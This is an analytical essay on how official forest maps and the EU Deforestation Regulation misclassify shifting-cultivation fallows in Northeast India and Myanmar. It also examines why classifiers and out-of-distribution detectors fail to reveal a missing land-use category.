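Officials name shifting cultivation as a cause of forest loss even though they cannot look up its extent. According to Down To Earth's *Every northeastern state reports loss in forest cover*, the Forest Survey of India did so in its 2021 report, after Manipur had lost 249 square kilometres of forest cover in two years, Nagaland 235 and Mizoram 186. In February 2025 the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) told parliament that the decline in some northeastern states "can be attributed to the shifting cultivation practices", along with other human activities and natural calamities.

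Morung Express' *Nagaland links jhum, monoculture crops as drivers of forest loss* (2026) reports another such statement, made by Nagaland's government in the tribunal case that began with the Global Forest Watch figures. In an October 2026 affidavit, the government said the major causes of loss in the state include shifting cultivation and the spread of single-species cash crops on private and community land. If those crops are rubber or areca palm, however, the forest survey counts them as forest under the national definition once their canopy closes.

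These statements may all be true, but a forest cover map can't support them, as the imaginary village shows. Its 1,000 hectares are still in a twelve-year rotation, and fallows still count as forest after four years, but this time there are also 200 hectares of old forest next door. The map then shows 700 hectares of forest, made up of 500 hectares of older fallow and the 200 of old forest. The table compares what the map would show after five histories, once the new land use is established and any planted trees have grown.

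| What the village does | Mapped forest | Change on the map | Change in old forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 700 ha | 0 | 0 |
| Shortens the fallow to eight years | 600 ha | −100 ha | 0 |
| Extends the twelve-year rotation into the old forest | 600 ha | −100 ha | −200 ha |
| Replaces the old forest with cashew | 700 ha | 0 | −200 ha |
| Replaces the whole rotation with rubber | 1,200 ha | +500 ha | 0 |

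The second and third histories look identical on the map, although only the third destroys old forest. The fourth destroys just as much old forest, but the map shows no change. Abolishing shifting cultivation and planting rubber looks best on the map, and it is close to what governments in the region have been promoting.

Kurien and colleagues argue that to show shifting cultivation causes deforestation, a researcher must establish whether the whole rotation, not just a single plot, has expanded into forest that farmers had not previously disturbed. That also requires a reliable map of the undisturbed forest. They found that none of the studies blaming the practice had done this, and that those using forest maps from several dates had no class for shifting cultivation. The government's evidence has the same gap. India Water Portal's *Identification of drivers of deforestation in Meghalaya*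 ranks shifting cultivation first among the direct causes of deforestation in the Garo Hills, but also reports that the latest figures for its extent in the state date from 2008–09.

NITI Aayog, the Indian government's think tank, objected to the inference in 2018. In a report quoted by Mongabay-India, it warned that a fallow "may look like a forest when sensed from a remote satellite" but is a temporary phase that farmers have a right to end. The Mongabay-India article also gives the survey's forest cover for West Garo Hills as 78.8% in 2015, 77.2% in 2017 and 77.8% in 2019. People try to explain changes of a point or two like these, but they are small beside the 33 points that the survey's definition can't account for. The bias would cancel out between editions if it were constant, but that is unlikely while farmers are turning fields that don't count as forest into orchards that do.

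Kurien and colleagues mapped a single year, so their map cannot show whether the old forest was shrinking or whether shifting cultivation leaves it alone. Amba Jamir, a policy analyst in Nagaland, told Mongabay-India that farmers there clear old fallows and do not go into primary forest, but he offered no measurements. Farmers elsewhere in the tropics do clear primary forest.

The 2019 map does show that fallows are short, a problem that a forest cover map hides. If a rotation is stable, the length of the fallow is the area under fallow divided by the area under crops, times the years of cropping. In the imaginary village that is 833 / 167 × 2, or ten years. For West Garo Hills the team calculated 2.4 years, with a range from 1.4 to 4 across the district's eight blocks. This is probably somewhat low, since on most of the plots the team visited, farmers were planting again after four or five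 years. Even that is far below the ten years that earlier researchers considered the minimum for a sustainable rotation.

The team suspects that plantations are reducing the land available for fallow. Across the eight blocks, more plantation went with less fallow, but the correlation (−0.27) could easily be chance. The team's field observations are more persuasive. Farmers plant cashew, areca and rubber saplings straight into the ash alongside the first year's crops, and after the second harvest the field becomes an orchard. A map class for shifting cultivation therefore doesn't automatically help the practice's defenders, because it shows both how much land people depend on and how little rest much of that land gets.

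### Where the categories come from

The 1948 committee drew up its classes to answer questions about ploughland, and the forest survey to answer questions about trees; neither set out to hide hill farms. Lele (2025), who co-wrote the 2019 study, argues that any definition of forest reflects the benefits that the person defining it cares about. Foresters have long valued timber and so count teak plantations as forest, while conservationists count only natural forest. Local people may include open savanna with scattered trees because it is wild and uncultivated.

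*Misreading the African Landscape* (1996), by the anthropologists James Fairhead and Melissa Leach, is the best-known study of how such assumptions can lead people to get a landscape's history backwards. It examines Kissidougou, a prefecture of Guinea where patches of dense forest stand around villages in open savanna. Colonial officials, and experts after them, took the patches for the last remnants of a great forest that farmers had destroyed. Fairhead and Leach compared air photographs from 1952 with more recent satellite images, and checked both against old written descriptions and the villagers' own accounts. They found that woodland had mostly held steady or spread. The villagers had created many of the patches themselves, by settling in savanna and then planting trees, enriching the soil and keeping fire away from their houses.

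Every observer correctly identified the patches as forest and the land between them as savanna. But the experts had no category for forest that people had made, so they took the patches for forest that people had not yet cut. The satellite images helped to correct the error once somebody put them in chronological order and looked for change over time. This was one prefecture in a moist region where trees grow readily, so farmers elsewhere were not necessarily expanding forest too. The case still shows that experts can agree for a century because they share the same set of categories.

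*Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's study of classification systems, examines cases that fit no category. One of its main examples is the International Classification of Diseases, which doctors and statisticians use to record causes of death. Like most large systems, it needs residual categories, such as "other" and "not elsewhere classified", so that a clerk can always complete the form. These categories group cases that have nothing in common, and the totals omit the details that would distinguish them. But a reader who sees "other" at least knows that something did not fit.

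India's land use classes include no such label. "Culturable waste" serves as one, since it covers land left uncropped for any reason, but its name carries a judgement. Labelling 600 square kilometres "waste" suggests that somebody ought to put the land to use, while "other" might lead a reader to ask what is there. Dialogue Earth's *As India maps wasteland environmentalists debate definition* reports that the atlas classed almost 17% of India as wasteland in 2015–16, and that environmentalists object to the term as value-laden.

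Across the border in Myanmar, Rueff (2026) asked the people who use such land how they value it. Residents of 42 Naga villages in Layshi Township, in the northwestern hills, mapped their land, listed what they obtained from each part and scored the different land uses. They rated land under shifting cultivation as their most multifunctional land, ahead of forests, gardens and rice terraces, because it supplied the widest range of products, including food, medicines and building materials. The state commonly classes this land as "vacant" or "degraded".

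The scores are good evidence against calling the land "vacant", because that word is a claim about whether anyone uses it. They don't show that multifunctional land is the most productive, and a terrace may well yield more rice per hectare. They are also no evidence about erosion or forest loss, and they come from people with an obvious interest in keeping their land.

Myanmar's land law has a single category for vacant, fallow and virgin land, so it treats a resting field like an empty one. The 2016 land use policy recognises customary farming, but Thet Oo (2026) points out in *Climate Mitigation or Green Grabbing?* that the laws neither define nor protect it. When the government turns such land into a forest reserve to meet its climate targets, the people who farm it can become "illegal dwellers" on ancestral land. In Mongabay's *Naga tribes of Myanmar face loss of land and forest* (2020),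 critics of the amended land law warned that it could make land grabbing easier.

### What a map may reasonably merge

Defenders of the official maps can reply that every map simplifies and that no agency can give each local practice its own colour. Kurien and colleagues accept a version of this. They write that putting old forest, old fallows and tree plantations in a single class is appropriate for tracking stored carbon, but that a class that includes cashew orchards is useless for protecting biodiversity. The same data for West Garo Hills can thus yield a forest area of 46% or 10%, both correct, depending on the reader's purpose.

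India's environment ministry defends its definition with this kind of argument. The rules of the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, let each country choose a minimum canopy cover between 10 and 30% and a minimum area of up to one hectare. India chose the lowest canopy threshold and the largest area. This justifies using the label in reports under the treaty, but not using the resulting figure to decide where old forest survives or whether farmers are destroying it. The class is crude even as a guide to carbon, since a hectare with 10% canopy cover counts the same as one under closed canopy.

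A user can add up three of the 2019 map's eight classes to get a carbon map, but can't recover the fallows from a published total of 79%. That is a reason to record more classes than any one user needs, but finer classes also bring more mistakes. The team got the fallow classes wrong most often, even after months of fieldwork in one district, and the Forest Survey of India has to cover about 3.3 million square kilometres.

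The 2019 map also compromises by classifying any land that farmers have not cropped for 20 years as old-growth forest, because people in the district use the same name for both and the wildlife is similar by then. This cut-off hardly matters in West Garo Hills, where fallows older than 12 years are rare. But in Nagaland, where Jamir describes villages clearing fields from fallow forests up to 30 years old, the same rule would classify some farmland as old-growth forest and its next clearing as deforestation.

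## What happens when a rule acts on the map: the EU deforestation law

Buyers of rubber or cashew from the Garo Hills can currently ignore the official forest maps, even if the maps are wrong. An EU law will soon change that for some crops by making sales in Europe depend on whether each plot was forest and what has happened to it since 2020.

The EU Deforestation Regulation, adopted in 2023, covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, oil palm, rubber, soya and wood, along with many products made from them. Companies may sell these goods in the EU only if they are deforestation-free and their producers obeyed the relevant laws of the country of origin. For crops, "deforestation-free" means that the land has not changed from forest to farmland since 31 December 2020. The first company to put the goods on the EU market, usually the importer, must file a due diligence statement that includes the coordinates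 of the plots. A crop plot larger than four hectares needs an outline, but a single point is enough for a smaller one.

Lawmakers have postponed the law's start twice. The latest amendment to the main text, *Regulation (EU) 2025/2650 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), sets the start date at 30 December 2026 for most companies and 30 June 2027 for most micro and small businesses. The December date still stood in late October, according to Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026). The amendment also requires member states to set the maximum fine for a company at no less than 4% of its annual EU turnover, and to allow the confiscation of goods and revenue.

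Chambers' *EUDR review lands but the text stays* (2026) explains that a review in spring 2026 left the law's main text unchanged. But in July, the European Commission removed leather, retreaded tyres and several other goods from the list of products the law covers, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels adopts implementation measures for EU's Deforestation Regulation* (2026). It also added soluble coffee and some palm oil derivatives, which the law will cover from 30 December 2027.

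The law doesn't cover most crops in a traditional rotation. A family that clears a fallow for upland rice or cassava can sell the harvest to anyone. Selling gets harder if the family plants a crop the law covers. Of the three main tree crops in the Garo Hills, the law covers only rubber.

### A fallow on the cut-off date

The law defines forest as land of more than half a hectare with trees higher than five metres and canopy cover above 10%, or with trees able to reach those thresholds where they stand. The definition excludes land that is mainly under agricultural or urban use. Rubber and oil palm plantations count as agricultural use, so replacing a forest with rubber is deforestation under EU law, though not on the Lao map.

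Most fallows in the humid tropics will reach the law's physical thresholds for forest if farmers leave the trees alone. Whether a fallow counts as forest therefore depends mainly on whether the land is still in agricultural use.

Take a plot of three quarters of a hectare that a farmer cleared in 2012 and cropped until the end of 2013. On the cut-off date the plot had been fallow for seven years and had trees taller than five metres and a closed canopy. In early 2022 the farmer cleared it again and planted rubber among the rice. Anyone comparing an image from 2020 with one from 2022 would see woodland replaced by a rubber field.

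The law lists "set-aside agricultural areas" as agricultural use, and the European Commission has tried to define how long that status lasts. Its *Draft Commission Notice on the Guidance Document for Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (May 2026) describes fallow as farmland "at prolonged rest before re-cultivation", which may be part of a farm's crop rotation. Under the draft, such land generally remains in agricultural use for ten years. The draft puts "ten" in brackets, but EUSTAFOR's *EUDR*, a commentary by the association of European state forests, gives the same limit. The finished guidance appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 20 July, according to MLex's *New EU deforestation guidance clarifies due diligence, product scope rules* (2026). The guidance doesn't bind the courts, and only the European Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

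Under the ten-year rule, the 2022 rubber is deforestation-free. The plot was fallow farmland when the farmer cleared it, so no forest became farmland. Other histories lead to different answers, even though the first four plots below could look much the same in an image from 2020.

| History of the plot | Age of fallow at the end of 2020 | Age when cleared for rubber | Status under the draft guidance |
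|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped until 2013, cleared in early 2022 | 7 years | 8 years | Farmland throughout, so the rubber qualifies |
| Cropped until 2013, cleared in early 2026 | 7 years | 12 years | Unclear |
| Cropped until 2008, cleared in early 2022 | 12 years | 13 years | Probably forest, so the rubber fails |
| The same, but armed conflict prevented farming throughout | 12 years | 13 years | Farmland, if someone can prove the reason |
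| Never cropped, cleared in early 2022 | Old forest | Old forest | Forest, so the rubber fails |

The second plot is a problem because the law bans crops from land "subject to deforestation" after the cut-off date, whatever the land was on that date. On a literal reading, a fallow can become forest when it passes ten years in 2024, and clearing it in 2026 is deforestation. A 2020 forest map could correctly show the plot as farmland and still not settle the case. The opposite reading, that land in agricultural use in 2020 stays exempt, is more generous to farmers but fits the wording less well.

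The exception in the fourth row covers land that farmers could not return to because of conflict, flooding, illness, a lawsuit or similar difficulties. The reason must hold for the whole period, and the exception doesn't apply to land that national law designates as forest. A farmer who follows a fifteen-year rotation has a weaker case. The European Commission mentions crop rotation as a normal reason for fallow, but it allows more than ten years only where farming "could not be resumed", and nothing prevented this farmer from resuming it.

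Another possible defence has no time limit. The same draft treats land mainly under agroforestry as agricultural and follows FAO in including systems where crops and trees alternate on the same land, which is close to a description of shifting cultivation. But FAO's definition also requires people to use the trees deliberately, and fallows usually regrow by themselves. A farmer could answer that people manage and harvest the regrowth. However, FAO's definition of forest includes abandoned shifting cultivation land with regenerating trees, which weakens the defence. The Commission's chapter on agricultural use never mentions shifting cultivation by name, so the national authorities that enforce the law could reasonably disagree about how to classify it.

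The ten-year rule is more lenient than the five-year limit in India's land use statistics, but it creates a similar incentive. A farmer who might later want to plant coffee or rubber is safest recutting every fallow before its tenth year.

### Satellite images or land registers

In disputes over whether a stand of trees is a forest, the European Commission gives the actual state of the land priority over land registers and cadastral maps (official maps of property boundaries), so a standing forest still counts as forest even if the register lists it as a field. But these records can complement satellite data in disputes over whether people farmed the land in the past.

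The best evidence for the farmer with the seven-year fallow is therefore a dated series of images. It should show a clearing in 2012, crops for two seasons and then steady regrowth, as in the reconstructed fields near Tefé. Free Landsat images go back far enough, but cloud may have hidden the cropping years.

Land registers will often add no evidence, because a village without land papers has none to give an importer. Where records exist, their categories may hurt the farmer. An Indian land record could list the seven-year fallow as "culturable waste", which doesn't suggest that the land is part of a working farm.

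A crop can also pass the EU law's deforestation test but fail its other condition, that the crop was produced legally in its country of origin. Where national law bans shifting cultivation, or treats fallow fields as vacant land, as Myanmar's does, an importer might conclude that the crop is illegal, however accurate the satellite images are. A national law that doesn't recognize fallow could then keep the crop out of the EU, even though the crop meets the EU's own definition of deforestation-free.

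### The EU's forest map for 2020

An importer with thousands of suppliers is unlikely to study decades of images for each plot. It is much cheaper to compare the plot's coordinates with a map of forest in 2020 and a record of later tree cover loss. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has produced a free map of forest in 2020. *GFC2020*, by Bourgoin, Verhegghen and colleagues, describes the second version of this map, which labels each ten-metre pixel of the world's land as forest or non-forest.

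The team built the map by combining existing maps rather than training a new classifier. To include everything that might be forest, they merged maps of tree cover, mangroves and planted forests, and added land that loggers or fires had temporarily cleared. They then removed trees that don't meet the legal definition, such as those shorter than five metres or those on cropland, in tree-crop plantations or in towns. Finally, they corrected visible faults and applied the half-hectare minimum. Applying the minimum also fills any gap smaller than half a hectare inside a larger forest, so a small field surrounded by trees can appear as forest on the map even after decades of cropping.

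The team applied a separate rule to shifting cultivation, removing places where the Global Forest Change data recorded a loss between 2001 and 2020 that another dataset attributed to shifting cultivation. But they kept forest regrowth older than five years on the map as forest. They also did not apply the five-metre height test in tropical moist forest, including regrowth there.

The seven-year fallow therefore probably appears as forest, although the Commission's guidance would treat it as farmland for another three years. The same conflict affects any fallow that was between five and ten years old on the cut-off date. The map's exception is sensible if the aim is to avoid missing recovering forest, but it means that even a perfect reading of the satellite data would give these plots the wrong legal label. Younger fallows can also be mislabelled, because the rule removes them only if an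 earlier clearing is on record, and small clearings are often missing from the loss data.

Bourgoin and colleagues tested the map against 21,612 sample points that experts had labelled as forest or non-forest, mainly from high-resolution images. The results below are percentages of the land area.

| Mapped as | Truly non-forest | Truly forest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-forest | 64.0 | 2.5 | 66.4 |
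| Forest | 6.0 | 27.5 | 33.6 |
| Total | 70.0 | 30.0 | 100 |

The map's overall accuracy is just over 91%. For forest, the commission error is 18% and the omission error about 8%. The map tends to show too much forest, as expected from a method that starts with all possible tree cover. The commission error is highest in Africa, at about 25%, and lowest in Asia, at 12.5%.

A farmer has more reason to care about how much of the land that is truly non-forest the map labels as forest, which is 6.0 / 70.0, or about 9%. This average understates the error for farms with trees on them, because it includes deserts and open grassland. The map was right at 98% of the sample points with no trees or shrubs. It wrongly showed forest at 28% of the points on "other wooded land", and at 43% of the points on non-forest parcels surrounded by forest, where many shifting cultivators have their plots. The last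 two figures come from simple counts of sample points, so they don't give exact error rates for the land as a whole.

The test may also miss the mistake that matters here, which is mapping fallow as forest. The experts looked for images taken close to the cut-off date, and in such an image a seven-year fallow can look like any other young forest. If an expert labelled it as forest, the map's error would appear in the accuracy table as a correct result.

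Companies and authorities may still use the map, but it does not settle disputes. The Commission describes it as optional and without legal value, and they may use any other map or data they prefer. Its proper role is to help people decide which plots to examine more closely.

### Why most flags can be wrong

When violations are rare, even a good screen can be wrong about most of the plots it flags. As an invented example, suppose an importer screens 10,000 plots, of which 100 are on land deforested after 2020. The screen catches 90 of those violations but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 plots, which is 495.

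| | Violation | No violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

share of flags that are right = 90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

The screen classifies about 95% of plots correctly, but about 85% of its flags are wrong because the 5% error rate applies to compliant plots, which outnumber violating ones 99 to 1. In mapping terms, the flag has a producer's accuracy of 90% and a user's accuracy of 15%.

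The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common violations are. With the same error rates, if one plot in ten were a violation, the screen would catch 900 and wrongly flag 450, so two thirds of its flags would be correct. If one plot in a thousand were a violation, fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. A screen that works well on an active deforestation frontier can therefore perform badly in an old farming district, even if its error rates are the same in both places.

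The wrong flags would also be unevenly distributed. Such a screen flags a plot if the map shows forest there in 2020 and the loss data show a later clearing. A coffee grove that the map mistakes for forest will usually pass, because nobody has cut it down since 2020. A fallow that a farmer recut in 2022 is likely to meet both conditions. Suppose 900 of the 9,900 lawful plots are such fallows, and the screen wrongly flags 45% of them but only 1% of the permanent fields.

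| Lawful plots | Number | Wrongly flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent fields | 9,000 | 90 | 1% |
| Fallows recut since 2020 | 900 | 405 | 45% |
| Total | 9,900 | 495 | 5% |

The shifting cultivators hold 9% of the lawful plots but receive 82% of the wrong flags. The importer sees only the average error rate of 5% and has no reason to suspect this. Fixing the treatment of fallows so that the shifting cultivators' plots also had an error rate of 1% would reduce the wrong flags from 495 to 99, and nearly half of all flags would then be right. Improving the map everywhere else without changing the fallow rule could remove at most 90 wrong flags.

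Importers also buy lots that combine goods from many farms. The European Commission does not let a company blend compliant and non-compliant goods and declare a percentage, so one non-compliant plot can disqualify a whole shipment. If each lawful plot has a 5% chance of being wrongly flagged, a lot from 50 farms has only an 8% chance (0.95^50) of passing without a wrong flag. This assumes that errors occur independently. In practice they cluster, so lots from districts with permanent fields would pass more often, and lots from fallow landscapes would hardly ever pass.

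### Will buyers drop small farmers?

Critics of the law warn that buyers will leave small farmers out of their supply chains. The cost of checking flags makes this plausible. Suppose it costs €200 to send someone to a flagged plot, and the importer earns €50 a year from its crop. Checking all 585 flags would cost €117,000, while dropping every flagged plot would cost about €29,000 a year in lost profit and remove the risk of a fine. The importer could drop the plots even knowing that most of the flags are wrong. For a 500-hectare plantation, the same visit would be a trivial expense.

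The reply is that a map only starts an inquiry, and that free public data are good enough for that. The example supports this, since the 585 flagged plots contain 90 of the 100 violations, while 585 plots picked at random would contain about six. A team that can visit only a few hundred farms should therefore use the screen. EU law also doesn't treat a flag as proof. An importer can answer it with older images, records or a visit, and authorities must consider whether outside complaints are well founded before acting on them. As Bourgoin and colleagues note, full risk assessments are required only for goods from countries that the Commission rates as standard or high risk, which spares some farmers the screening altogether.

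Both arguments can be right, because the reply describes what a careful authority or importer would do with a flag, while the warning describes what a busy importer might do before any authority is involved. The law requires importers to keep doubtful goods off the market, but it doesn't require them to finish an inquiry or to keep buying from a farmer whose plot is probably fine. Authorities examining a complaint can hold hearings for the companies involved, but the farmer is not listed among those who can be heard.

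Under the 2025 amendment, a small producer in a low-risk country can file a single simplified declaration and give a postal address instead of coordinates. But this applies only to producers who put their own goods on the EU market or export them from it, and few shifting cultivators are likely to export directly to Europe. A hill farmer who sells rubber to a local trader does not benefit, because the importer files the statement.

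There is no enforcement record yet to show whether the law excludes farmers, because its obligations have not started. Any farmers who have already lost buyers because of the law lost them to preparations for it, and separating this effect from changes in prices, harvests and ordinary business would take careful comparison. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions Implementation of the EU Deforestation Regulation* (2026) includes a question about how to reduce a related risk, that companies will avoid certain supply chains or high-risk countries. The European Parliament and Council have ordered a review by 30 June 2030 that must cover the effects on smallholders, Indigenous peoples and local communities.

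That review will need more than the EU's own records. The EU's information system holds statements about goods that companies decided to sell, so a plot that an importer rejected during screening may not appear in it. To find the farmers whose plots were rejected, researchers would have to compare buyers' supplier lists from before and after the screening, or ask in the villages.

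## How to detect that the categories do not fit

A wrong label is hard to trace once an importer has dropped a farmer. Mapmakers have a chance to catch it earlier, when they label examples and test the classifier. But testing won't reveal a missing category if the testers use the same labels as the map, as with the invented map that had no label for shifting cultivation.

This can happen even in a careful project. *Global drivers of forest loss at 1 km resolution* (Sims, Stanimirova and colleagues, 2024) used a neural network to classify the main cause of forest loss in every square kilometre with enough recorded loss. The seven possible causes are permanent agriculture, mining and energy, shifting cultivation, forest management, wildfire, settlements and infrastructure, and other natural disturbances. A journal published the map in 2025, and the World Resources Institute has since extended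 it to cover 2001 to 2025.

To test the map, interpreters labelled 3,574 new plots with the same seven causes, plus a "noise" label for places where the recorded loss had never happened. The map matched their labels about 90% of the time, which is a good score for choosing among seven causes. But if some of the loss had an eighth cause, both the interpreters and the network would have given it one of the seven.

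### Why a classifier can be sure of something it has never met

The classifier's own probabilities don't reveal the gap either. Most neural classifiers, including this one, compute a raw score z for each label and turn the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. With K labels, it is:

probability of label k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

The denominator is the sum of all the possible numerators, so the probabilities add up to one whatever the image shows. For example, a hypothetical classifier with three labels might be given an image of a wheat field, which resembles its training examples, and then one of a shrimp pond, which resembles none of them.

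| | Forest | Permanent cropland | Town | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat field, raw score | 2.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 | |
| Wheat field, probability | 4.7% | 94.3% | 1.0% | 100% |
| Shrimp pond, raw score | −4.0 | −1.0 | −5.5 | |
| Shrimp pond, probability | 4.7% | 94.3% | 1.0% | 100% |

The pond scores six points lower on every label. But lowering every score by the same amount multiplies every term in the formula by the same factor, which cancels out, so the pond also gets a 94% probability of being cropland. That figure is only the probability of cropland if the land is one of the three labeled types. Some detection methods use the raw scores instead, but training usually rewards only the differences between scores, so a new kind of land won't necessarily score low.

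The problem persists in recent systems that pick from a list of written choices. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (October 2026) reports tests of three such models on lists with every correct choice removed. The models' mean confidence in their answers ranged from 0.49 to 0.87, depending on the model and the dataset.

### The plots that the mapmakers dropped

People who label images can report doubts that softmax scores can't capture, and Sims and colleagues recorded them. Nine analysts examined high-resolution images and time series for each training plot. They identified the cause of more than half the loss in the plot and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Two senior analysts reviewed every plot and reinterpreted some. The team then dropped 831 of the 7,786 plots, about 7% of the total because confidence was still low and 4% as noise.

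Dropping doubtful examples is normal and sensible, because a classifier learns from wrong labels as readily as from right ones. Only 564 of the remaining 6,955 plots showed shifting cultivation, so a few dozen bad guesses could have made that class harder for the classifier to recognize. A noise plot has no cause of loss for the classifier to learn.

But dropping low-confidence plots from the training data can also remove the evidence that seven causes are too few. An analyst may see a plot clearly and find that no label on the list describes it. The obvious response is to choose the nearest label and mark it as low confidence, and the plot is then dropped along with the ones that nobody could see clearly.

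Suppose that 78 of the 7,786 plots (1%) showed an unlisted practice, and that the analysts gave half of them a low confidence rating. Those 39 would make up 7% of the roughly 545 low-confidence plots that were discarded, so someone reviewing the discarded plots would see the practice seven times as often as someone reviewing the whole collection. The other 39 would stay in the training data with wrong labels that looked reliable, and they would be easy to overlook because they made up only about half a percent of the plots.

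Most of the real discards probably came from poor imagery rather than from categories that did not fit. Sims and colleagues explain that plots kept a low rating where there was no high-resolution imagery and the team had no other reliable way to identify the cause. Because poor images and a poor list of categories can lead to the same rating, analysts also need to record why they were unsure. The published data files have an optional notes column for explaining a medium or low rating, and the team released the low-confidence plots too. Where an analyst left a note, anyone can therefore separate the plots that the analyst could not see well enough from those that were clear but fit no category.

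The team also used the models' uncertainty to help choose 2,607 extra training plots. It picked places where the map was visibly wrong, where the two leading causes were within one percentage point of each other, or where two models disagreed. This is an efficient way to find places where classes are hard to tell apart. But the analysts labelled the extra plots from the same list of seven causes, which could help the models distinguish those causes without revealing an eighth. Searching for near-ties would also miss the shrimp pond, whose leading label is 90 percentage points ahead of the next.

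### Second labels and second maps

The analysts noted a secondary cause of forest loss as well as a main one in 22% of the final training plots. The finished map shows only the dominant cause in each cell, as Land & Carbon Lab's *Global drivers of forest loss at 1 km resolution* (2025) warns users.

In these data, a secondary cause, such as a mine next to farms, accounts for a smaller part of the loss in the same square kilometre. Smaller cells would separate the two causes without any new category. To find a practice that falls between two categories, analysts would have to give two labels to the same clearing. For example, when a farmer in the Garo Hills plants cashew among the rice, the same clearing holds both a crop in a rotation and the start of a permanent orchard. If the same pair of labels keeps turning up on single clearings, the list may lack a category between them.

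Permanent agriculture and shifting cultivation are likely to be one such pair on the 2025 map, because their definitions overlap. Permanent agriculture covers cropping systems that "may include a fallow period", and shifting cultivation covers temporary fields that later regrow, so a farm with two-year fallows could reasonably get either label. Second labels take extra time, though, and they don't help when a practice resembles nothing on the list, because both labels are then wrong.

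Researchers can look for a missing category without any new labelling by comparing two existing maps that use different label sets. For each class on one map, they count which classes the other map shows in the same places. Random errors scatter, but a missing category tends to produce a large, consistent block of disagreement, as with the fields and fallows of the Garo Hills that official sources had recorded under other names.

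Sims and colleagues compared their map with an older global map that had fewer classes. The older map attributed 95% of African forest loss to shifting cultivation, while theirs attributed 39%. They left "other natural disturbances" out of the comparison because the older map had no such class. That makes sense for comparing totals, but the cells in that class are the most useful ones for finding a missing category. Looking them up on the older map would show which classes it had assigned to losses from storms, landslides and insects.

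Comparing two maps won't reliably reveal a category that both lack, because the maps can agree and both be wrong. Disagreement can also come from different years, cell sizes or boundaries. It doesn't show which map is right, so someone still has to look at a sample of the places where the maps differ.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Computer scientists have tried to automate the search for inputs that fit no known category. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines open-set recognition as sorting known kinds of input into their categories and rejecting unknown kinds. Out-of-distribution detection is the broader task of spotting inputs that differ from the training data, which can include a familiar object photographed with a new sensor.

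Methods for both usually compute a novelty score for each input and reject the input if its score exceeds a threshold. Some derive the score from the classifier's output and treat a low probability for the most likely category as a sign of novelty. Others measure how far an input lies from the training examples in the network's features, the internal numbers from which it computes its output.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that neither approach measures novelty. A low top probability means that the label is hard to choose, which also happens when a familiar image shows two of the classifier's categories at once. The top probability can also be high for something new. For example, a classifier for cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of them if the image happens to contain features that distinguish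 the two animals.

Distance-based detectors can also fail, because a network need not learn features that its task doesn't require. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats', and a distance-based detector achieved an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In Li and colleagues' larger test with 14 image classifiers, output-based detectors set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

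Adding a class for "anything else" works only if its designer can guess roughly what will turn up. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Larger models trained on more data do better, but progress is slow. In a hard test, any detector using the features of even the largest model they examined would have an error of over 5%.

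Detectors can do much better when developers have good examples to stand in for the unknown categories. In *CUBE*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an insect classifier to learn a separate boundary around each known species, using other labelled species as examples of what falls just outside it. They tested it on Central American data from the benchmark in *Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025). The version that also used each photograph's location reached an average AUROC of 98.4%.

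The results were weaker on photographs from a different source, Barro Colorado Island in Panama. AUROC was still 96.1% without location data, but the share of alarms that were correct, averaged over all thresholds, was only 38.8%. Unknown species were probably rare in that test, and rarity raises the share of false alarms, as it did for the importer's screen. Adding location data made the results slightly worse. To copy the method, a mapmaker would also need labelled examples of practices that resemble the missing one, so someone would already have to know what those practices are.

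Researchers have paid relatively little attention to satellite images, according to *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025). One recent test comes from Pereira, dos Santos and Najman (2026), in *Few-Shot Open-Set Hyperspectral Pixel-Wise Classification with Spatial Aware Label Propagation*. They used aerial images with around 200 spectral bands and hid some of the labelled classes, such as oats and alfalfa on farmland in Indiana, to see whether a method would reject those pixels. Their main measure combines accuracy a on the known classes with accuracy b on the hidden ones:

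H-score = 2ab / (a + b)

The score is zero if either accuracy is zero. With five labelled pixels per known class, their best method scored about 91% on a Florida coastal site and 87% on Californian farmland, but only 60% on the Indiana farmland. An older technique that they adapted for comparison labelled 72% of the known pixels in Florida correctly but recognised none of the hidden ones.

Even the good scores are for classes that someone had already named. Pereira and colleagues excluded unlabelled pixels from the scoring because some might belong to known classes. That was the only fair way to score the test, but a category that nobody had named would most likely be among those pixels.

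A model that already recognises thousands of concepts can still have this problem. *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 models that match images to phrases, using 560 concepts that included "cultural blindspots". No model recognised as many as 60% of the images in the harder set. Luo and colleagues chose those images partly because an older model matched them poorly, so low scores are unsurprising. The slow progress is more informative, since the average rose only from 51.4% for models released in 2024 to 52.4% for those released in 2025.

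### A familiar image with an unfamiliar meaning

All these detectors look for inputs that are unusual in some way. A shrimp pond may well be unusual for a classifier trained on fields and towns, but a cleared fallow has the same felled trees, ash and bare soil as any other small clearing. Its image is therefore familiar, even though the label set has no category for clearing as a step in a rotation.

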